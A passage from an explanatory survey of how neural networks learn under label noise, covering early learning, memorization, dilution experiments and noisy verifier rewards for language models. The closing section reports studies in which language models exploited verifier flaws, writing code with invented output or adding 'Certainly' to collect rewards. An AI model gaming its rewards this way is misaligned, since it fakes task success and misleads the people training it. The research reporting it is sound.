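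Arpit and colleagues also tested whether regularizers could slow memorization without hindering the learning of the true pattern. For each regularizer and each strength, they trained one network on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and another with random labels. A useful regularizer should lower training accuracy on the random labels without lowering held-out accuracy on the true ones. Dropout came closest, especially in combination with adversarial training (training on images altered to change the prediction). Zhang and colleagues had found that regularizers did little to stop memorization, but they mostly used default strengths. Arpit and colleagues tried dropout rates up to 0.9, and they claim only that regularization limits the speed of memorization. No network in this experiment trained on a mixture of true and random labels, so the results don't show how much dropout helps when 30% of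 the labels are wrong.

### Why correct labels win at first

The explanation lies in how gradient descent adds up the influence of many examples. Take two classes, cat and dog. Let $q_i$ be the probability of "cat" that the network gives to image $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the given label is "cat" and 0 if it is "dog". One step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes the weights by

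$$\Delta\Theta=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-q_i)\,\nabla_\Theta z_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $z_i$ is the network's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog". The label enters only through the factor $y_i-q_i$, which can be read as a push: positive toward "cat", negative toward "dog", and larger the further the prediction is from the label.

Now take 100 images of cats, 70 labeled "cat" and 30 labeled "dog". Each image has some features that all the cats share, such as ears and whiskers, and some unique to it, such as a particular background. Suppose the network starts undecided, with $q=0.5$ for every image, and at first learns only from the shared features, so that $q$ changes by the same amount for all 100.

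| Probability of "cat" | Push per correct label | Push per wrong label | Total push on shared features | Wrong labels' part of the squared pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 35 − 15 = +20 | 30% |
| 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 28 − 18 = +10 | 49% |
| 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | 21 − 21 = 0 | 70% |

In the first row, all the pushes are equally strong, so the majority outweighs the minority. The shared features get a total push of 20 toward "cat", while a feature found in only one image gets a push of 0.5. Shared features therefore change 40 times as fast, and the network learns what cats look like before it has learned much about any single picture.

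As $q$ rises, the correct labels push it up less and the wrong labels push it down more. At $q=0.7$ the two effects cancel on the features the images share. At this stage, called early learning, the network classifies all 100 images as cats, including the 30 labeled "dog".

Training continues past this point because the pushes don't cancel on features that belong to single images. A mislabeled cat gets a push of 0.7 toward "dog" through its own background, more than twice the push that a correctly labeled cat gets toward "cat". The wrong labels' share of the squared gradient in these individual features, shown in the last column, has grown from 30% to 70%. The probability of "cat" gradually falls for each mislabeled image, and once it drops below one half, the network reproduces the wrong label.

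In this idealized version, the network keeps what it learned about cats and stores the exceptions separately. Real images share backgrounds, angles and colors, so fitting one wrong label also shifts the predictions for images that resemble the mislabeled one.

### A proof for linear classifiers

Liu and colleagues prove that this sequence occurs even in a linear classifier. Their data form two round clouds of points in $p$ dimensions, one centered at a unit vector $v$ and the other at $-v$. Each label has a probability $\Delta$ of being replaced by a coin flip, so the noise rate is $\varepsilon=\Delta/2$. At the start of training, the average gradient step along $v$ is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.3$ this is 0.4, the same surplus of 70 over 30 as in the cat example.

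If the clouds are tight enough, and the number of dimensions is between $(1-\varepsilon)n$ and $n$, then three things hold with a probability that approaches one as the dataset grows:

1. Gradient descent at first moves the classifier toward the correct direction $v$. Its accuracy on the mislabeled examples is at most 50.01% at the start and above 99.99% by a certain step $T$.
2. Up to step $T$, the average squared push of the correctly labeled examples shrinks, and that of the mislabeled ones grows.
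3. If training continues forever, the classifier reproduces every label, including the wrong ones.

The third result depends on having many dimensions. With 1,000 examples and 20% wrong labels, the classifier has between 800 and 1,000 dimensions. Only one of them separates the true classes, and the others are enough to fit the mislabeled examples. To prove this, Liu and colleagues count the labelings that no straight boundary can produce and show that the noisy labeling is almost never one of them.

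The theorem does not establish how long the classifier keeps following the true pattern after step $T$, or how much accuracy on new data it loses by memorizing. In a deep network the same factor, label minus prediction, multiplies each example's contribution, but the features it acts on change during training. The proof therefore explains why early learning is plausible in deep networks, but the evidence that it happens there comes from experiments.

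### Two conditions for early learning

A network learns the true pattern first only if correct labels are in the majority or, with more than two classes, are at least the largest group. In the cat example, the shared features settle where the probability of "cat" equals the share of "cat" labels. With 45 correct labels and 55 wrong ones, that probability is 0.45, so the network learns to call cats dogs, as early and as quickly as it would have learned the truth.

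This has to hold among images that share features, not just in the dataset as a whole. The blurred cats in the earlier table of feature-dependent noise fail this condition, although only 30% of all the labels in that table are wrong. A network that can recognize blur would learn the cats' wrong labels during the early phase, so guarding against late memorization would not prevent it.

Early learning also requires errors that share no pattern of their own. Suppose that the 30 mislabeled cats are all lying on sofas, and no other animal is. At the start, the feature "sofa" gets a push of 15 toward "dog" with nothing to oppose it, 30 times the push on a feature found in one image. The network then learns the errors almost as fast as it learns the cats. (Consistent flips by an attacker can create such a pattern.)

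Uniform noise at a moderate rate meets both conditions by design. Real errors need not.

### Human errors are easier to fit

Wei and colleagues collected human labels for CIFAR-10. To compare human errors fairly with random ones, they generated a synthetic counterpart to each set of human labels, with the same rates of confusion between classes but with errors on random images within each class. They trained a ResNet-34 on both kinds of labels. It reached 92.92% on the clean labels.

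| Human label set | Noise rate (ε) | Clean test accuracy, human errors | Clean test accuracy, synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.03% | 87.77% | 92.12% |
| One worker per image | 17.23% | 85.02% | 91.03% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.21% | 77.69% | 86.69% |

The noise rate and the confusion between classes are the same in each row, so the gap of four to nine points comes from which images the errors fall on. Wei and colleagues also tracked how many mislabeled images the network classified wrongly with more than 95% confidence, and found that it fit human errors more easily than synthetic ones. They attribute this to people making mistakes on misleading images. A cat that an annotator mistakes for a dog shares features with real dogs, so the correctly labeled dogs help the network fit the wrong label. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes,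 the gap was only 1.2 points.

Wei and colleagues call this memorization, but not all of it is memorization in the sense used here. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) estimates, for the same images, how likely a network is to predict the given label when the image is in the training set and when it is left out. Both probabilities were high for more of the human errors than of the synthetic ones. In these cases the network predicted the wrong label without having seen it, so it must have learned the error from other images. Waiting for a late memorization phase to begin won't catch such labels.

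The pattern extends beyond small photographs. In *AlleNoise* (2024), a study of text classification, models memorized real-world errors more than any of four synthetic kinds. Training methods that reduced memorization did not always raise accuracy.

Early learning still occurs when the label errors are human, though. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10. They recorded how often its predictions disagreed with the given labels.

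| Labels | Wrong labels in the sample | Disagreement after 2 epochs | Disagreement after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Human, majority vote | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Human, one worker | 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| Uniform errors | 20.3% | 22.0% | 0.2% |
| Human, any wrong label | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Uniform errors | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% |

After two epochs, the network disagreed with about as many labels as were wrong, whether the errors came from people or a random generator. After 40 epochs, it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. Pretraining probably helps, because a network that already has good features for animals and vehicles needs very little training to find the true pattern.

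### Web errors behave differently again

Labels from image searches contain other kinds of errors. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, collected 212,588 images from Google searches and had three to five people check whether each label was correct. They then replaced between 0% and 80% of the images in two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 varied classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models), with wrongly labeled images from the web. For comparison, they made versions with uniform errors at the same rates.

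Jiang and colleagues treated the drop from a network's best accuracy during training to its final accuracy as a sign of early learning. With uniform errors, the drop grew large as the noise rate rose, consistent with the findings of Arpit and colleagues. With web errors, it was considerably smaller, and on Stanford Cars it was close to zero. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks "may not learn patterns first" when the errors come from the web.

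The small drop with web errors could also mean that fitting them does little damage. The size of the drop depends both on how much the network learns before it fits the errors and on how much fitting them lowers its accuracy. Web errors did less damage than uniform ones. For networks trained from scratch on Stanford Cars, the best accuracy averaged over all noise levels was 77.7% with web errors and 53.8% with uniform ones. Many of the wrong web images show something outside the listed classes. If a search for one car model returns a photograph of a model that isn't in the dataset, the network can fit that label without misidentifying any listed car. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether networks fit web errors sooner than uniform ones.

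### Early stopping

If a network learns the pattern first and the errors later, the obvious remedy is to stop training in between, which is called early stopping. Practitioners usually track accuracy on a held-out set and keep the weights from its peak.

The held-out labels don't have to be clean if their errors are uniform. A network with clean accuracy $a$ agrees with noisy labels at a rate of

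$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a+\frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}\,(1-a),$$

which rises with $a$ as long as correct labels are the largest group. With ten classes and ε = 0.3, a network with 90% clean accuracy scores 63.3% on the noisy labels and one with 80% scores 56.7%, so the better network still comes out ahead. This breaks down when the errors follow a pattern, because a network that has learned the errors then gets credit for them.

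Stopping also ends the learning of difficult but correctly labeled examples. Liu and colleagues therefore let training continue and add a penalty that holds each prediction near its own earlier values:

$$L_{\mathrm{ELR}}=L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\big(1-\langle p_i,t_i\rangle\big).$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $p_i$ is the network's current class probabilities for example $i$, $t_i$ is a running average of past ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a cat is mislabeled "dog" but the network has already recognized it as a cat, the penalty offsets the push toward "dog". With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels redrawn, this method raised accuracy from 81.88% with ordinary training to 89.15%. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, it did slightly better on human errors than on synthetic ones, by up to 1.6 points, which is further evidence that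 networks trained on human errors also have an early phase, before they memorize the errors, that the method can use.

Researchers now disagree about whether large modern networks need early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labeled images, plus 1,400 automobiles with random "cat" or "dog" labels. As usual, small and shallow networks got worse at classifying cats and dogs as they fit the automobiles. Larger, deeper convolutional and residual networks reached their best accuracy after they had fit every random label, and then stayed there.

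Automobiles are mild noise for this test, because an automobile labeled "dog" doesn't contradict anything about cats or dogs. So Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 additional images of cats and dogs. The larger deep networks again reached their lowest error after fitting all the random labels, though some trained with squared-error loss then got visibly worse. With cross-entropy and data augmentation, all five architectures stayed close to their lowest error. But only about 10% of the labels in this version were wrong, because half of the random labels are correct by chance when there are two classes. The runs with up to 80% random labels used automobiles.

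They also solve a simplified model exactly, which shows that such behavior is possible in principle. A share $\rho$ of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The learner is a kernel model with two parts: a linear part of strength $\mu_1$, which picks up the rule, and a remainder of strength $\mu_\star$, which makes it possible to fit individual examples. Stopping early helps only if

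$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star}>\left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\rho)^2}-1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

The threshold is about 1.03 when a tenth of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are, so early stopping helps a wider range of kernels as the noise grows. Below the threshold, accuracy keeps improving until the model fits every label. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open whether deep networks reach a comparable balance, and nobody has shown that they do.

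In contrast, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned networks reached their highest test accuracy well before the end of training. Removing the labels their method flagged as wrong and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. These settings had more classes and mostly more wrong labels, with noise rates up to about 60%, and the errors were in the classes being tested. The safest reading is that large networks can do without early stopping when few labels are wrong, but that late training is still harmful when many labels in the tested classes are wrong.

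### The small-loss rule

Early learning can also be used to find the wrong labels. In the cat example at $q=0.7$, a correctly labeled cat has a loss of $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.36, and a mislabeled one has a loss of $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20. The small-loss rule treats the examples with the lowest losses as correctly labeled, and the network trains mainly on those. A well-known version, co-teaching, trains two networks at once, and each learns from the examples on which the other has a small loss.

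Even when the rule works, the examples it selects are ones the network already handles well, so they have small gradients and contribute little to training, as Liu and colleagues point out. The rule also works only for a limited time, because wrong labels have a small loss too once the network has memorized them. Li and colleagues measured this decline on the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10. After the networks had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels, a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

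A wrong label can leave a detectable trace even after a network has fit it. Li and colleagues show that an example's gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident in its label, but the pattern of which weights the gradient would change can remain. For a cat labeled "dog", this pattern differs from those of both correctly labeled dogs and correctly labeled cats, but it matches the cats' pattern once the label is corrected. A test based on this ranked a wrong label above a right one 94% to 96% of the time in the same fully fitted networks. The test does worst on labels that are easy to confuse. On human labels for CIFAR-100, it caught 54% of the errors between unrelated groups of classes but only 28% of those within a group, such as labeling one kind of tree as another.

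Results also vary with how the network is trained. Many medical classifiers now keep a large pretrained network frozen and train only a small classifier on its features. *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested the small-loss rule in this setting on photographs of skin lesions with 20% or 40% wrong labels, and reports that it "fundamentally fails" because the losses of right and wrong labels overlap by 53% to 61%. The failure looks less severe in the paper's own figures. With uniform errors in 40% of the labels, 95.2% of the examples in the lowest-loss 39% had correct labels, compared with 60% in the whole set. When the errors instead swapped similar diagnoses, 82.2% of the selected examples had correct labels at nearly the same selection rate, and 68.4% did when about 60% of the examples were kept.

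With the same swapped diagnoses, co-teaching reached an overall accuracy of 68% but recognized no cases from the three rarest classes. This did not happen on a more balanced set of blood-cell images. A likely reason is that a network learns rare classes late, so correctly labeled examples from these classes still have high losses when co-teaching selects which examples to keep, and it discards them along with the mislabeled ones.

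## How much uniform label noise can a network tolerate, and why?

A network can tolerate uniform label noise at almost any rate below the point where labels stop carrying information, provided it has enough correctly labeled examples. This is because uniform errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and largely cancel out, while correct labels reinforce one another. The network does best if training stops before it fits every label.

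### Up to a hundred random labels for each correct one

Rolnick and colleagues ran their dilution experiments on three image datasets. They trained ordinary networks, without any method for finding or correcting label errors, and tested them on clean labels. The table shows the highest α (random labels added per correct one) they tried on each dataset.

| Dataset | α | Noise rate (ε) | Total training labels | Best network | Clean test accuracy |
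|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89.1% | 6.06 million | 4-layer convolutional network | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 81.8% | 550,000 | 101-layer residual network | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 7.7 million | 18-layer residual network | 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest guesses, so guessing scores 0.5% on ImageNet.

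Noise tolerance depended on the type of network. On MNIST, a perceptron, which has a single layer of weights, reached only about 40% accuracy at α = 100. MLPs lost accuracy more slowly than the perceptron but faster than the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer network kept more of its accuracy than convolutional networks with four or six layers. Larger networks tolerated this noise better even though they have more capacity to memorize errors.

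Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favored some wrong classes over others. On MNIST at α = 20, they varied the frequency of the most common wrong label with a parameter δ. At δ = 0, all wrong labels are equally common. At δ = 0.5, the most common wrong label exceeds its chance frequency by half as much as the correct label does, and at δ = 1 the two are equally common. Accuracy stayed close to the uniform result until δ came near 1. The choice of which wrong label to favor made little difference, although a randomly chosen digit lowered accuracy slightly more than the one most easily confused with the true digit.

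Random labels do the most harm on images from the classes the network has to learn. Adding randomly labeled images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, reduced a six-layer CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only about half as much as adding randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images. Adding white noise images with random labels didn't reduce it at all, probably because those labels change how the network responds to features that photographs don't have.

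### The tipping point

Uniform noise makes the labels less reliable without changing which label is most likely. For an input $x$, let $m^*_k(x)$ be the probability that its true class is $k$, and $m_k(x)$ the probability that its given label is $k$. The label $k$ can arise in two ways: either the true class is $k$ and the label is right, or the true class is another one and the error happens to land on $k$. With $c$ classes, this gives

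$$m_k(x)=(1-\varepsilon)\,m^*_k(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}\big(1-m^*_k(x)\big)=\Big(1-\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{c-1}\Big)m^*_k(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{c-1}.$$

The last term is the same for every class, and so is the factor in front of $m^*_k(x)$. As long as that factor is positive, the class with the highest true probability also has the highest noisy probability. A Bayes classifier for the noisy labels then makes exactly the same predictions as one for the clean labels. The factor reaches zero at

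$$\varepsilon=\frac{c-1}{c},$$

which Oyen and colleagues call the tipping point. It is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. At the tipping point the labels are fully random, and beyond it the order reverses, so the true class becomes the least likely label. (Errors that favor particular classes or inputs can have much lower tipping points.)

With dilution, the factor simplifies to $1/(1+\alpha)$. This is never zero, so no number of added random labels can bring a dataset to its tipping point. For example, suppose a badly written digit is a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4. At α = 100, its label is "4" with probability 0.105, "9" with probability 0.103, and each other digit with probability 0.099. The differences are tiny, but "4" is still the most likely label and "9" the second most likely.

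Oyen and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data with two to ten classes and 100 training points per class. A small network kept most of its clean test accuracy until the noise rate approached the tipping point for that number of classes, then lost it rapidly.

### The noisy loss function

The tipping point describes an ideal classifier. To explain why gradient descent can find a good one, Rolnick and colleagues consider what happens when each training step averages over an unlimited number of labels. A label then has a probability of $1/(1+\alpha)$ of being one of the correct labels they kept, and otherwise is equally likely to be any of the $c$ classes. The cross-entropy loss becomes

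$$H_\alpha=-\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\big\langle\ln p_{\text{true}}\big\rangle-\frac{\alpha}{c\,(1+\alpha)}\sum_{k=1}^{c}\big\langle\ln p_k\big\rangle,$$

where $p_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$, $p_{\text{true}}$ is its probability for the true class, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. The first term is the ordinary loss on correct labels, multiplied by $1/(1+\alpha)$. The second term comes from the random labels. It is smallest when all classes have equal probability, so it favors no class.

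The effect on training follows from the gradient. For one image, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's score for class $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,(p_k-y_k)+\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\Big(p_k-\frac1c\Big),$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. At the start of training, an undecided network gives every class a probability of about $1/c$, so the second part vanishes. What remains is the gradient for clean labels, in the same direction but $1+\alpha$ times smaller.

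As the network becomes more confident, the second part pulls its probabilities back toward equality. The two parts balance when the network's probabilities match the label frequencies. At α = 100 with ten classes, these are 0.109 for the true class and 0.099 for each of the others. The probabilities are nearly equal, but the true class still ranks first, and accuracy depends only on the ranking.

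Rolnick and colleagues tested this by training a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST with $H_\alpha$ and no random labels. Its accuracy did not fall as α rose. The accuracy lost with actual random labels must therefore come from the limited number of labels in each training step and in the dataset.

In practice, a batch of 128 examples at α = 100 averages only about 1.3 of the kept correct labels, and the pushes from the other 127 or so cancel only roughly. The combined push from the correct labels grows in proportion to batch size, while the random remainder grows with the square root of batch size. Going from 32 examples to 256 should therefore raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 2.8. Rolnick and colleagues compared batch sizes in this range and found that larger batches gave higher accuracy under noise.

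A lower learning rate has a similar effect, because it spreads learning over more batches. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate that worked best for clean labels made training unstable when the labels were noisy.

### Counting the labels for one digit

Counting labels shows this cancellation. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. At α = 100, each image appears once with its correct label and, on average, 100 times with a random one. The images of one digit therefore have about 6,000 original correct labels and 600,000 random ones, which are spread roughly evenly over the ten digits. That makes about 66,000 correct labels, compared with about 60,000 for each wrong digit.

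A lead of 6,000 is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between the counts of any two digits among the random labels has a standard deviation of about 346, so the lead is about 17 standard deviations. A network that learns which features the sevens share can therefore rely on "7" being the most common label for images with those features.

For a single image, the correct label's lead is small compared with chance variation. Of the image's 101 labels, about 11 are correct and about 10 go to each wrong digit. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the correct label would be the most frequent for only about one image in six. A network that memorized each image's most frequent label would get about 84% of its training images wrong, so a network that reaches 91% accuracy on new images must be combining evidence from many images.

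The number of images that need to share a pattern depends on α. In a group of $m$ images of the same class, the correct label leads each wrong one by about $m$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\alpha m/c}$. The lead is at least three standard deviations when

$$m\ge\frac{18\,\alpha}{c}.$$

With ten classes, this is 18 images at α = 10 and 180 at α = 100. If only 50 images in the dataset show a seven with a crossbar, a network trained at α = 100 may not learn from their labels that these are sevens, although it can easily learn this from clean data.

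### How much correctly labeled data a network needs

The amount of correct data needed should therefore grow roughly in proportion to α, which is close to what Rolnick and colleagues measured. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a convolutional network needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Across all the noise levels and accuracy targets tested, the amount needed grew slightly faster than α. Networks learned poorly below the threshold, but above it their accuracy leveled off at a similar value regardless of the noise level.

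The full training set grows much faster than the number of correct labels in it. The 2,000 correct labels came with 20,000 random ones, and the 10,000 correct labels came with half a million.

Learning theory gives nearly the same scaling. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, define the relative signal strength κ, which compares how far the most likely class leads the others under the noisy labels and under the clean ones. For uniform noise with dilution, κ is $1/(1+\alpha)$ everywhere. They prove that a classifier chosen to make the fewest errors on the noisy labels, with no correction for noise, has an expected error that exceeds the best possible by at most about

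$$\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac Vn},$$

where $n$ is the total number of labels and $V$ measures how flexible the set of available classifiers is. (The formula leaves out logarithmic factors.) With $N$ correct labels, $n=(1+\alpha)N$, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{(1+\alpha)V/N}$. Keeping it constant requires $N$ to grow in proportion to $1+\alpha$. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 would then take 4.6 times as many correct labels, compared with the factor of five measured on MNIST.

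Zhu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, no method that has only noisy labels to work from and makes no further assumptions can avoid the factor $1/\kappa$. Ignoring the noise is therefore close to the best general strategy. But the upper bound, like guarantees based on the VC dimension, is uninformative for a network that can fit any labeling of its training set. So when they applied the result, they trained only a linear classifier, on features that a network had learned without labels. It achieved the best results at the time on the human-labeled CIFAR images.

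When data are scarce, noise can reduce accuracy even at rates well below the tipping point. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three older kinds of classifier on 8,000 MNIST images with some labels flipped uniformly at random. They call the flips an attack, although the flips were not chosen for the damage they would do. At ε = 20%, logistic regression, a linear model, fell from 90.1% to 83.0% accuracy, while a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost less than one point. Both were trained on the same noisy data, and the tipping point was much higher, at 90%, so the difference comes from how each method handles the errors.

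### Why replacing correct labels does more damage

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that test accuracy fell steadily as they randomized more of CIFAR-10's labels. Unlike in the dilution experiments, however, the number of correct labels fell as the noise rose, and training continued until the network had fit every label.

Randomizing each label with probability $p$ is like keeping a fraction $1-p$ of the correct labels and diluting those by $\alpha=p/(1-p)$.

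| Experiment on CIFAR-10 | Labels kept | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize half the labels | 25,000 | 1 |
| Randomize 80% of the labels | 10,000 | 4 |
| Randomize 90% of the labels | 5,000 | 9 |
| Add ten random labels per correct one | 50,000 | 10 |

The last two rows have almost the same proportion of random labels, but the dilution experiment kept ten times as many correct ones. Even with only 5,000 kept, the correct label is still the most common one in each class. When 90% of labels are random, the 5,000 images of one class have about 950 correct labels and 450 for each wrong class. A learner that could pool all the images of a class could still identify the correct label, but many finer patterns within the class would have too few correct labels to stand out.

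Interpolation, or fitting every training label including the wrong ones, lowers accuracy further. The effects of random labels cancel out only in what the network learns from many images together. When the network goes on to fit each image's label, it loses some of what it learned this way, which is why test accuracy can peak before training ends (the early learning effect). In most of the dilution experiments, the network could not fit every label because the same image appeared with contradictory labels.

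However, the contradictions alone don't explain the tolerance. Rolnick and colleagues also trained a network on 2,500 correctly labeled MNIST images and randomly labeled images from the rest of the dataset, without repeating any, and got essentially the same results as with repeated images. It isn't clear how closely that network fitted its random labels.

Training length appears to affect how much label noise a network tolerates. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained small convolutional networks for three epochs on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, at noise rates from zero to 100%. Each error replaced a correct label, as in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, yet clean test accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate approached 90%. Since so few epochs leave little time for memorization, this suggests that much of the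 steady loss in the earlier experiment came from fitting the errors. The two experiments used different networks, though, so comparing them can't show how much of the loss this explains.

Priebe and colleagues also prove that some deep networks reach the accuracy of the Bayes classifier under uniform noise at any rate below $(c-1)/c$, as the amount of data grows without limit. The proof relies on uniform noise preserving the order of the class probabilities, as derived above, and on the network being consistent, meaning that its estimated probabilities approach the true frequencies of the noisy labels as the data grows. For networks with more weights than examples, the proof uses a consistency result that requires a suitable starting point, step size and number of training steps, so the theorem doesn't cover every large network trained in the usual way. Priebe and colleagues did not check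 that the networks in their experiments were consistent. The theorem also doesn't give the amount of data a network needs to come close to the Bayes classifier's accuracy.

### Conditions of the dilution experiments

The headline accuracies depend on the choice of learning rate as well as a large supply of correct labels. For each noise level, Rolnick and colleagues trained networks at four learning rates and reported the best result. Anyone training on data with an unknown noise rate would need some way to choose the learning rate.

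Noisy test labels would make that choice difficult at high α, because they shrink the difference between two networks' scores by a factor of $1+\alpha$. At α = 100, networks with 91% and 81% clean accuracy differ by only 0.1 percentage points on noisy labels, while a score on 10,000 such labels varies by about 0.3 points by chance. Rolnick and colleagues say that experts still need to check test sets, and that clean labels always work better than the same number of noisy ones.

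They also exclude errors chosen by an adversary. In the count for one digit, the random labels are harmless because they split almost evenly among nine wrong digits. An attacker with 600,000 labels to assign could make them all the same wrong digit, or put them on the images where they do the most harm.

### Random errors in the rewards of language models

Language models face a related problem when they learn from rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models for mathematics and programming, the model writes several answers to each problem. A program called a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it judges the answer correct and 0 if not. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The usual measure of how an answer compares with the rest of its group is its advantage,

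$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one of four answers gets a reward of 1, its advantage is about 1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each.

Verifiers make mistakes. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, for example when a program passes tests that are too weak. A false negative rejects a correct answer, perhaps because it is written as "1/2" where the answer key has "0.5". Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze what happens when both errors occur at random. A correct answer then has an expected reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one has an expected reward equal to the false-positive rate. The difference is

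$$J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR},$$

and the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, correct answers become more common. At zero there is nothing to learn from, and below zero the model learns to give wrong answers. When both error rates equal $e$, $J$ is $1-2e$, the same factor by which uniform noise shrinks the signal in classification with two classes.

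In this model, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result. Rad and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write Python code, and it improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. Errors still lowered its accuracy after a fixed amount of training. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026), the language model reached 20.8% with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

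*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment. It used arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a computer can generate without limit and check exactly. The researchers could therefore add precisely specified errors to a perfect verifier and measure true accuracy throughout. The models saw each problem only once, so they couldn't memorize its errors. The experiment covered two model families, and repeats with three random seeds gave the same overall pattern. The table shows how often a single answer to a new problem was correct after 500 training steps.

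| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
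| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Both models tolerated random errors fairly well. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect as a delay, though the larger model was still 13.5 points behind after training with half of its correct answers rejected.

Errors that the model could learn to trigger were far worse. When the word "python" earned a reward, the models began writing code with an invented output instead of doing the arithmetic. When "Certainly" earned a reward, they mostly kept their correct reasoning and added the word at the start, but they stopped improving because nearly every answer was rewarded. The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them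 on both sides, yet it led to worse results. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit the error, and training went almost as well as with exact rewards.

Other experiments show that tolerance of random errors varies between models and training methods. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions and still raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 4.82% to 72.02%. Training without errors raised it to 75.85%. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. Gupta and Joshi also cover a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of that loss may be due to the training settings, which left out a standard limit on how far each update can change the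 model.

How the errors are grouped seems to matter as well. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests an answer passed. In one condition, each time a problem came up, they reversed the test results of all its answers together with probability $p$. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the clean one. Accuracy late in training was within one point of the clean result up to $p$ = 20%, although the data are also consistent with a true loss of almost three points at 20%. Reversing individual answers at $p$ = 10% appeared to do more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, but this condition had only two runs.

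*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes that such training is robust to noise. Earlier work had reported large gains from training on mathematics problems whose answer keys were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were correct. They removed these and trained a Qwen model on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

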